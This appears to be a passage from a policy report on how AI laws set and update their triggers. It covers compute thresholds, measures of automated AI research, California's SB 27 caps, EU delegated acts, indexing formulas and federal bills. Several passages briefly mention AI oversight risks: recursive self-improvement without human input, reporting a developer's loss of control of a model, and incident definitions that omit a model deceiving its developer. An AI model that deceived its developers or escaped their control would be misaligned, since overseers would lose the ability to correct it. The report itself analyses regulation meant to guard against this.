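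Researchers have only recently begun to measure one important part of this, skill at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

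The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The same runs look quite different when judged only by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used to reach it. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. If a legislature had tied a duty to a sudden speed-up, its choice between these two sensible measures would therefore have determined whether the duty took effect.

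A line at the level of human experts would also have been hard to apply.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Only Opus 5.5 is clearly above 1, and none of the three is clearly below it. If uncertainty were resolved against the developer, the duty would already have applied to Opus 4.8. At the recent rate, going from 0.84 to 2.30, almost one and a half doublings, takes a little over four months, which is a short time for a legislature.

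Detection took longer than that. The trend broke with the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not publish their result until October 2026. At a three-month doubling time, the multiplier would have risen about tenfold in those ten months.

There are good reasons not to write this measure into law yet. The tasks can be scored quickly and cleanly, unlike much frontier research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving. An automated reviewer searched 540 of the models' final submissions for ideas with no precedent in the literature and found none, so a trigger that required models to invent something new would not have fired.

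In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also recommend tracking what happens inside companies. Their measures include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing, and what share of its research budget goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to staff. They warn that no single measure is reliable. The capital share, for instance, would also rise if chips became more expensive.

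Some companies already publish figures of this kind. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what value of its metrics would trigger a limit. The paper also cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, some of whom doubted that anyone could define a useful red line. One said that red lines become less relevant to the risk as they become more concrete.

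Their own proposal tests people instead of models. An independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody can, work on it stops until somebody can, and repeated failures suspend the whole unit's permission to release models. This standard stays the same as models improve, and a company can fail it at any level of automation. It needs a fair number of audits, though. If one project in ten has nobody who understands it, 20 random audits have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is one in fifty, the chance is 33 per cent.

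### California's proposed caps

The cap proposed in California Governor Newsom's November report would apply to recursive self-improvement, which he describes as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". If a law used that definition, a company might never meet it, because of the words "without human input". Claude could lead 99 per cent of Anthropic's research, and one person's approval of the results would still count as human input.

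California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which uses adjustable limits, on 7 December. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power a company can spend on self-improvement and make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

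Companies would also publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety work and advancing their models, and independent evaluators would verify these reports. The office could require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to reducing risk, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Before taking any such step, the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

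The competing approach is to set a single threshold. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another package from the same day that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium needs no quarterly decisions, but whether it applies depends on the definition of "self-improving", and companies would fight over that definition because the consequence is so severe.

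Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports SB 27, though he writes that a year ago he would have worried too much about the state applying it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI researcher known as roon has mixed feelings about the bill because it limits shares of computing. One good reason for concern about these limits is that a share doesn't measure how much research the computing produces. Suppose the office sets the cap at 20 per cent and wants to keep the amount of research that AI systems can do under it constant. If the company's total computing stayed the same, the office would have to lower the cap as models chose experiments more efficiently.

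| Time since the cap began | Cap needed if efficiency doubles every 3 months | Cap needed if it doubles every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 3 months | 10 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 6 months | 5 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 12 months | 1.25 per cent | 11 per cent |

These figures assume that the *TasteVal* result carries over to frontier research, which nobody has shown. But they give an idea of how much the office would have to decide every quarter, with formal findings based on contested evidence. If the company also bought more chips, the cap would have to fall even faster.

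A waiting period works better here. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. If efficiency doubles every 14 months, the newest model is about 1.6 times as efficient as a nine-month-old one. If it doubles every three months, the newest model is eight times as efficient. The rule therefore restrains a company more as progress speeds up, without anyone having to detect the change. Auditors would still have to work out which uses of a model count as AI research, which is difficult when a company uses the same coding agent for research and for fixing its website.

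*AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes basing computing limits on how long a skilled team would need to get from the models already available to dangerous ones. This accounts for the moving baseline, because the limit has to come down as better public models shorten that time. Nobody can measure the time directly, so the limit would depend on expert estimates.

### When graduated duties work better

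Measurement error matters less under a graduated duty than under a single threshold. The bank buffer, for example, could be replaced by a rule that requires the full 2.5 per cent above a gap of 6 and nothing below it. If the true gap were 5 but the estimate could be off by 2 points either way, that rule could require either nothing or the full 2.5 per cent, while the graduated buffer would vary less.

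| Estimated gap | Single line at 6 | Graduated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.31 per cent |
| 5 (correct) | 0 | 0.94 per cent |
| 7 | 2.5 per cent | 1.56 per cent |

Under the single line, a modest error can impose the entire duty on a bank that should have none, while the same error under the graduated rule changes the buffer by about 0.6 points. Firms also have less reason to stop just short of a step when each one adds little to their duties, and officials have less reason to hesitate.

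If the gap rises by one point a year, the graduated duty begins four years before the single line takes effect but reaches full strength four years after it. This works well when half the duty gives about half the protection, as with capital or water cuts, but badly when partial measures achieve almost nothing. A laboratory whose security keeps out most intruders can still lose its model weights to the most skilled one, so a security requirement probably belongs at a single, early line. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests a duty that suits gradual change better. Once automated research passes a risk threshold, companies would have an incentive to move computing and staff into safety work or new applications, which they could do a little at a time.

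Graduated duties also give officials more chances to fail to act. The Colorado River cuts took effect because the states had already agreed on the numbers, whereas the bank buffer often stayed at zero because somebody had to decide to raise it. SB 27 is more like the bank buffer, since the office has to justify each change. The bill would be stronger if it set a schedule that tightened the cap every quarter unless the office found that it should not. Officials would keep their discretion, but the public would be better protected if they did nothing in a given quarter.

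Even then, the bill would do little about developers unknown to the state. A company outside the five fastest laboratories would face no cap, no matter how much of its research AI systems were doing, and it would not appear in the monthly reports.

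## Changing a trigger after the law is passed

SB 27 would let a state office change the bill's limits every quarter. The compute thresholds that set the scope of existing AI laws are harder to change. Only the state legislatures can change the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The European Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold without a new law. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, this is one of a few exceptions to the rule that only new legislation can amend the AI Act.

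### New legislation

Passing a law is usually the slowest way to change a number in a trigger. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act became law more than three years later. Congress left the $50 billion threshold for banks in place for eight years.

Legislatures can act much faster when they face a deadline. Under the original AI Act, strict duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission published a proposal to amend the act on 19 November 2025, as Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) records. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to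 December 2027 and August 2028. It is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months after the proposal and 25 days before the duties were due to begin.

Lawmakers left the compute threshold unchanged when they were amending the act. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. France and Germany had wanted a higher threshold since at least the summer of 2025, but the Commission, which could change the number itself, preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* for the news service MLex.

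### An agency that can only recommend

California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions for SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this duty to reassess with the Commission's power to amend.

If the department recommends a lower threshold on the first due date, a bill could pass by September 2027 and the governor could sign it by October. Most California statutes take effect on the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from January 2028, a year after the recommendation. At the eight-month halving rate, the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen by a factor of 2.8 in that year. The legislature can act faster with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but it can also choose not to act.

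Recommendations can work well if somebody has to respond to them. Britain's Low Pay Commission advises on the minimum wage each autumn, and the new rate normally applies the next April. Ministers can set the rate by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, but must give Parliament reasons if they depart from the advice. They have accepted nearly all of the commission's advice. California could copy the duty to give reasons without giving the department any new power over the threshold.

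### The Commission's unused power

The EU's quicker route is a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend or add to the parts of a law that the legislature has authorized it to change. Changing the compute threshold this way takes three steps.

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes its draft for four weeks of comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
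3. Either body can block the act within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. If neither does, the act takes effect.

Once a draft exists, the process can therefore take as little as four months. In July 2025 the Commission was planning to brief member states on an update that September. In February 2026 an internal note set out the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among them, but Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the criteria for designating models with systemic risk were among the items the Commission moved down the list. On 9 April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and governments had urged an update and that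 the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi also expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold in the following months.

Since then, the Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts whose work includes model classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It appointed them on 1 June, two months before it could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. By early December, there was no public sign of a delegated act to change the threshold. The supposedly quick route of delegated acts had produced nothing in 16 months, although an amending regulation had passed through the slower legislative route in less than half that time.

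The act does not make clear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, calls for adjustments that reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. But European Commission guidance describes the aim as continuing "to single out the most advanced models", which is a reason to raise it. The guidance also mentions adding further thresholds, so the Commission could try to do both.

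The act also gives no deadline. Under Article 51 the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary", and the Commission decides when that is. A deadline would give a court something to enforce. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015. Sweden would have had a much weaker case without the deadline. The criteria followed in September 2017, nearly four years late.

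### The regulations planned in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, set a date and a clearer purpose for changing the compute threshold. The state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the threshold by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The threshold had to cover models that posed a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harm. In choosing it, the agency would have considered how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm. That wording suggests the threshold would fall as algorithms improve.

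A nine-member board would have had to approve each change. Its members would have included people from the AI industry and the open-source community, and experts in weapons, AI safety and the security of critical infrastructure. No member would have been allowed to have a financial interest in a regulated company. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original threshold of 10^26 would have stayed in force until the agency acted.

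But the agency could have changed only one of the trigger's two conditions. A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency couldn't change that figure. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, a model trained with that many operations would have cost about $14 million and still been exempt.

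The bill also raised the cost floor each year in line with California's consumer prices, although computing generally gets cheaper while other prices rise. Suppose inflation is 3 per cent a year and the price of a chip-hour halves in two years. The cost floor would then be about $106 million, enough to buy about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The law would exempt some training runs above its original compute threshold, however low the agency set the new one.

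### A threshold that moves by formula

Automatic indexing works better when the index tracks whatever makes the number outdated. In 1976 Congress required companies to notify the government of mergers above $15 million. Inflation and larger deals pushed more mergers over that threshold, and by 2000 the agencies were receiving about 4,900 notices a year. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million and tied later increases to the size of the economy. Notices fell to about 1,200 in 2002, partly because there were fewer mergers. The Federal Trade Commission now publishes a new threshold each January, which takes effect about a month later. The 2025 threshold was $126.4 million.

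An equivalent for AI could set the threshold relative to the largest training run:

threshold = 10 per cent × largest known training run

If the largest known run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. Suppose the largest run doubles every six months, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. The table tracks a dangerous ability that initially takes 2 × 10^26 operations.

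| January | Largest known run | Threshold | Compute needed for the ability | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |

By 2029 a developer can reach the ability with a run 64 times smaller than the threshold. Even an ability that only the largest model has in January 2027 does not stay in scope for long. The run that produced it starts at ten times the threshold, a gap of 3.32 doublings. Each month the threshold rises by a sixth of a doubling and the compute needed falls by an eighth, so the gap closes in

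3.32 ÷ (1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 11 months

Setting the threshold at 1 per cent of the largest run would double this to about 23 months, but it would also cover every run above 10^25 at the start.

**If runs stop growing**, the threshold stays at 10^26 while algorithms keep improving. After two years, a run of 9 × 10^25 would achieve what took 7 × 10^26 at the start, and the law would not cover it. A threshold based on the largest run in history could never fall, even if developers switched to smaller runs, and one enormous failed run would raise it permanently. Using the largest run of the past year would let the threshold fall again, but would not account for better algorithms.

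**If the largest run is secret**, the threshold will be too low at first. Suppose the largest run is 2 × 10^27 but the largest published one is 5 × 10^26. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25 instead of 2 × 10^26, which errs on the side of caution. When the company publishes its figure, the threshold rises fourfold and the rule immediately stops covering every model in between, possibly including several of the company's own. A company could time its announcement to cause this, or exaggerate its figure. A false claim of 10^28 would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt nearly everyone.

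Developers could instead report their runs to the government in confidence. But the government has to publish the threshold, and anyone could multiply it by ten to get the secret figure. Rounding the threshold would hide the exact figure but make the threshold somewhat less precise.

A legislature could instead index the threshold to algorithmic efficiency, so that it fails less badly for fixed dangers. But estimates of efficiency vary widely. Over two years, the slow end of Epoch's range would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 3 × 10^25, and the fast end would lower it to 3.6 × 10^24. Whoever chose the estimate would in effect choose the threshold. The merger formula avoids this problem because the government already publishes one official figure for the size of the economy.

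### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to decide only if they dislike what will happen if they don't. From 2007, US rules required chemical plants to report to the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals that terrorists might use. Officials required security plans at the riskiest sites, about 3,200 by 2023. Congress had given the program an expiry date and renewed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the program lapsed on 28 July. Congress had still not restored it two years later.

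Almost nobody had voted to end the program. An expiry clause that ends the whole duty therefore lets a few opponents repeal it by delaying renewal. Legislators writing AI rules could let only the threshold expire. A statute might set it at 10^26 for two years and lower it to 10^25 after that unless the legislature chose another figure. Companies that disliked the lower threshold would have a reason to push for a decision, and the public would still have some protection if none came.

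### Tightening a treaty by vote

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the most successful procedures for changing a legal limit. Its members can "adjust" the controls on chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed countries voting. An adjustment doesn't need ratification by national parliaments, and it binds every member, including those that voted against it, about six months after formal notice.

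The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, CFCs, by the end of the century. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 changed this to a nearly complete phase-out by 1996. In September 2007 members agreed to phase out a second group of chemicals ten years earlier than planned, and the change took effect the following May.

Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted an amendment in Kigali in October 2016 to cut a group of gases that warm the climate. It came into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022.

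Members have reached consensus on every adjustment, perhaps partly because a country that holds out knows the others can outvote it. Expert panels also report at least every four years on the science and on substitutes, which gives members a starting point for each debate. The procedure would be harder to copy for AI, because members only had to agree on how quickly to cut CFCs, while an AI body would also have to keep reviewing whether training compute was still worth measuring.

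### Lists that need everyone's agreement

Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members change the control lists only by consensus, and each country then has to put the changes into its own law. In December 2013 members agreed to control certain software for breaking into computers. The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and security researchers objected that it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws. Members revised the wording in 2017, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

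Russia is a member and can block any change. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and several allies have increasingly acted outside the arrangement. In September 2024, for example, the US government imposed export controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment to match rules that like-minded countries were adopting.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 was supposed to give the United States a quicker way to control new technologies. It required the government to identify and control "emerging" technologies essential to national security. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including AI. By October 2020 it had listed 37 technologies, but Wassenaar members had already agreed to control most of them. The government issued its first control on the weights of general-purpose AI models in January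 2025, more than six years after the request for comments, and never enforced it.

The 2018 act explains some of the delay. It requires officials from several departments to take part and the public to have a chance to comment. The government must also consider whether a control would hold back American research, or achieve little because other countries sell the same thing. These are sensible questions to ask about a broad category such as AI, but they take a long time to answer. The June 2026 order against Anthropic cited the same act's power to impose interim controls and took effect in 90 minutes. Neither procedure does much to help the government act both quickly and carefully.

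### How much a legislature can hand over

EU treaties let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that political choices belong to the legislature, and struck down rules for patrols at sea that gave border guards powers over people they intercepted. The General Court applied a similar limit in 2018, in a case Dyson brought over energy labels for vacuum cleaners. EU law required the labels to reflect how much power an appliance consumes in use, but the Commission had chosen to test vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container. The court annulled the Commission's act because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law.

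Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 should be safe, since Article 51 expressly allows it. Replacing compute with company revenue would probably not be, because the legislature chose to classify models, not companies. Adding a threshold for inference compute falls between the two.

American courts have dealt with such triggers since the nineteenth century. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own duties he found unreasonable. Congress had decided what would happen, and the president only determined whether the condition was met, an arrangement lawyers call contingent legislation. *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further and let the president set the rate. President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound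 to six, under a law that required him to make up the difference between American and foreign production costs. The Court accepted this because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide him.

That test is still easy to pass. In June 2025 the Court used it to uphold a program under which the Federal Communications Commission sets the charges that pay for rural phone and internet service. A federal law that required an agency to keep a compute threshold low enough to cover models posing a stated risk would very probably pass too.

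Agencies have much less freedom when the statute is silent. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political importance, and *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Tailoring Rule had failed earlier because EPA changed numbers that Congress had fixed. But under *Loper Bright*, judges must still respect a power that Congress has expressly granted, so a drafter who wants an adjustable threshold should state in the statute that the agency may change it.

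Congress could not copy the EU's safeguard exactly, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that one house cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. To overturn an agency's new threshold, Congress would have to pass a resolution through both houses and then either get the president's signature or override a veto.

International bodies raise the further question of whether Congress can give lawmaking power to a treaty's members. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Montreal Protocol decision on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide, partly to avoid answering that question. But Congress had also ordered EPA to speed up its own phase-outs whenever members tightened the treaty's schedule. This is also contingent legislation, because the members' vote is the trigger and an American agency writes the rule.

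Each state legislature is bound by its own state's constitution. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), California's Supreme Court approved a proposal to pay firefighters in Alhambra at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The court saw Los Angeles's reluctance to overpay its own staff as a safeguard. A formula that ties a compute threshold to the largest training run has no comparable safeguard, because the companies it regulates would decide how large that run was.

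### Speed and predictability

A quick change to a threshold can take effect in the middle of a company's training run. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a developer starts a run of 8 × 10^25, which takes about 93 days on the chips assumed earlier. If an agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 on day 60, the developer has already passed it. This would be a small problem under SB 53, because the developer could still write its report. It would be more serious under a law like SB 1047, which required a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down before training began, because the developer could no longer meet those duties on time.

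A notice period solves most of this. If a new threshold applies only to runs that start at least six months after the announcement, the rules don't change for anyone in the middle of a run. At the eight-month halving rate, the delay leaves the threshold out of date by a factor of about 1.7, much less than the tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds. With one decision a year and six months' notice, the longest wait for a needed change is 18 months, which raises the factor to nearly five. An agency can allow for this by choosing a threshold that will suit the technology at the time the change takes effect.

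A faster procedure could loosen the rules as well as tighten them. France and Germany wanted the Commission to use its power to ease the burden on their own companies, and US officials raised the old limits on computer exports six times in a few years. Legislators who worry most about missing a dangerous model could let an agency lower the threshold but require a vote to raise it. The law would then sometimes cover harmless models for longer than it should. That is tolerable if the duty is a short report, but much less so if it is an independent audit every six months.

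## Combining triggers in one law

No single kind of trigger passes both the unknown-developer test and the gradual-onset test without help from other rules.

| Trigger | Reaches a developer nobody has identified? | Applies in time when risk rises gradually? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly: large runs, if the developer is honest or a cloud provider monitors them | Poorly: misses gains from better algorithms and longer inference |
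| Capability tests | Yes, if every developer has a duty to find out and is honest | Yes, with a fixed level and regular retests |
| Revenue or spending | Large companies only | Yes, for large companies whose duties are company-wide and recurring |
| Official designation | No | Possibly, but officials tend to act late |
| Registration | Partly, if suppliers and buyers check | Only if listed changes require a new notice |
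| Catch-all based on knowledge | Yes, if the developer learns of the dangerous use | Only for changes in use |
| Catch-all based on an official letter | No | Only if officials must review the evidence regularly |
| Serious incidents | Partly, after the harm | No |
| Near misses | Partly, after the event | Yes, if the danger causes visible failures |
| Trend measures | Only companies already covered | Yes, with a fixed baseline and an automatic response |

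These triggers fail for different reasons, so a law can use one to cover some of what another misses.

### How the EU classifies a model

The EU AI Act goes furthest in doing this. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model can enter that class in two ways. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, however little compute it took. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

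1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition or learning that it will.
2. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the class. The article sets no deadline for an answer.
4. The Commission may designate a model that nobody reported, or one that qualifies under other criteria.
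5. The developer of a model designated under those criteria can request a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.
6. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the class and keeps it up to date.

The duty to notify depends on high-impact capabilities, so a developer may legally have to notify even if its model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. But the presumption doesn't apply below that threshold, so in practice the developer has little reason to conclude that its model qualifies.

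The other criteria, listed in Annex XIII, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, the results of capability tests, reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. The act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The capability-test criterion includes autonomy and access to tools, which the European Commission says can decide a designation. The Commission could therefore designate a model that became dangerous because the software around it improved, even without new training. But the annex doesn't weight the criteria, as the score for global banks does, so a developer cannot calculate whether its model qualifies.

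Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the Article 51 conditions or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The second ground applies to models of any size. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority and lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate the model and request safety measures. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Commission may refuse.

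### What the EU has used so far

| Step | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 | Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the line by mid-2025 |
| Notification | Developers have sent information; no published count |
| Successful rebuttal | None known |
| Designation by the Commission | None known |
| Alert from the panel | None known |
| Published list of models | None found |

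Some of these steps may have happened in private. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission describes a year of confidential "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it still prefers to formal action. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to fine companies and order a model's withdrawal. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions, so officials evidently have a working list of them, even if the public has not seen it.

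In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before enforcement began. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until ten months into that year.

The act also has a gap for internal models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu). After the Hugging Face attack, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. He wanted officials to use their powers more actively.

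### Three federal proposals

The main American proposals all start from 10^26 operations and then add conditions about money.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra condition for any duty | Revenue above $50 million | None | $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Condition for heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | No separate tier |
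| Condition for the heaviest duties | No separate tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | No separate tier |
| Changing the compute line | Yearly recommendations from 2028 | An official can raise it but not lower it | Regulator reviews it on a fixed cycle |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act draft, unlike the state laws, applies a revenue condition even to the basic duties. The draft therefore covers fewer developers than a compute threshold alone would. It also includes triggers based on events. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, though the definition of such an incident leaves out a model deceiving its developer. The government could order an extra audit after an incident or a substantial change to a model.

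Representatives Obernolte and Trahan turned part of that draft into the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified. Large developers would also send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The bill measures revenue and spending as of the first day of each month, which avoids most of the delay in California's calendar-year test.

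Under the bill, an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary suspending a model would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on that model's outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it probably wouldn't cover a rival that distilled the model independently.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it stays flexible as capabilities change. The safety duties are flexible, since licensed evaluators judge whether a company's methods are adequate, but the scope is not. The bill requires officials to consider better algorithms when they set the compute threshold. Better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, but officials can only raise it.

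States could not fill the gap either. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the limit on state laws as targeting statutes such as SB 53. But the bill bars states from placing new duties on any AI developer, including those below 10^26, for catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, covers internal models as fully as released ones. Its spending condition applies even to a laboratory without customers. Because the condition counts spending on all of a company's training, cheaper chips would weaken it less than New York's old test, which counted the cost of a single model. Developers would report every quarter how much of their research is done by AI systems, and again within four business days of a material change. ARI and the Center for Data Innovation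 both eventually want a definition based on capabilities. Until then, the blueprint, like the two House texts, would not cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that no legislature has proposed. It imposes a light duty at a low compute threshold and reserves heavier duties for large developers of dangerous models.

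> 1. **Notice.** Anyone who starts training a general-purpose model and intends to use more than 10^24 operations must notify the Office within 14 days. The total includes affiliates' operations and those used to generate training data. If a foreign developer has not given notice, the first business to offer its model here must give notice before offering it.
> 2. **Capability.** Anyone who develops or modifies a general-purpose model, or gives notice of one, must keep a written determination of whether it reaches a danger level that the Office has published. Above 10^24 operations, the determination must be based on tests that the Office specifies, run before anyone outside the training team uses the model and every three months afterwards. Unless the tests show that the model is below every level, that person must apply the required safeguards and report near misses within 72 hours.
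> 3. **Size.** A developer with safeguard duties under paragraph 2 must also commission an independent audit every six months if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than that on AI research in the past year, or plan to spend that much in the next.
> 4. **Designation.** The Office may apply paragraph 2 or 3 to any model or developer for six months if it finds that the model probably reaches a danger level and publishes its reasons. The developer may appeal to a court.
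> 5. **Catch-all.** Nobody may supply a model of any size, or access to one, to a person they know is likely to use it to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Office may warn a supplier of such a risk by letter. The supplier is then treated as knowing of the risk for 45 days, or longer if a court extends the warning.

At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million. DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24, would have been above the threshold.

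### Four cases

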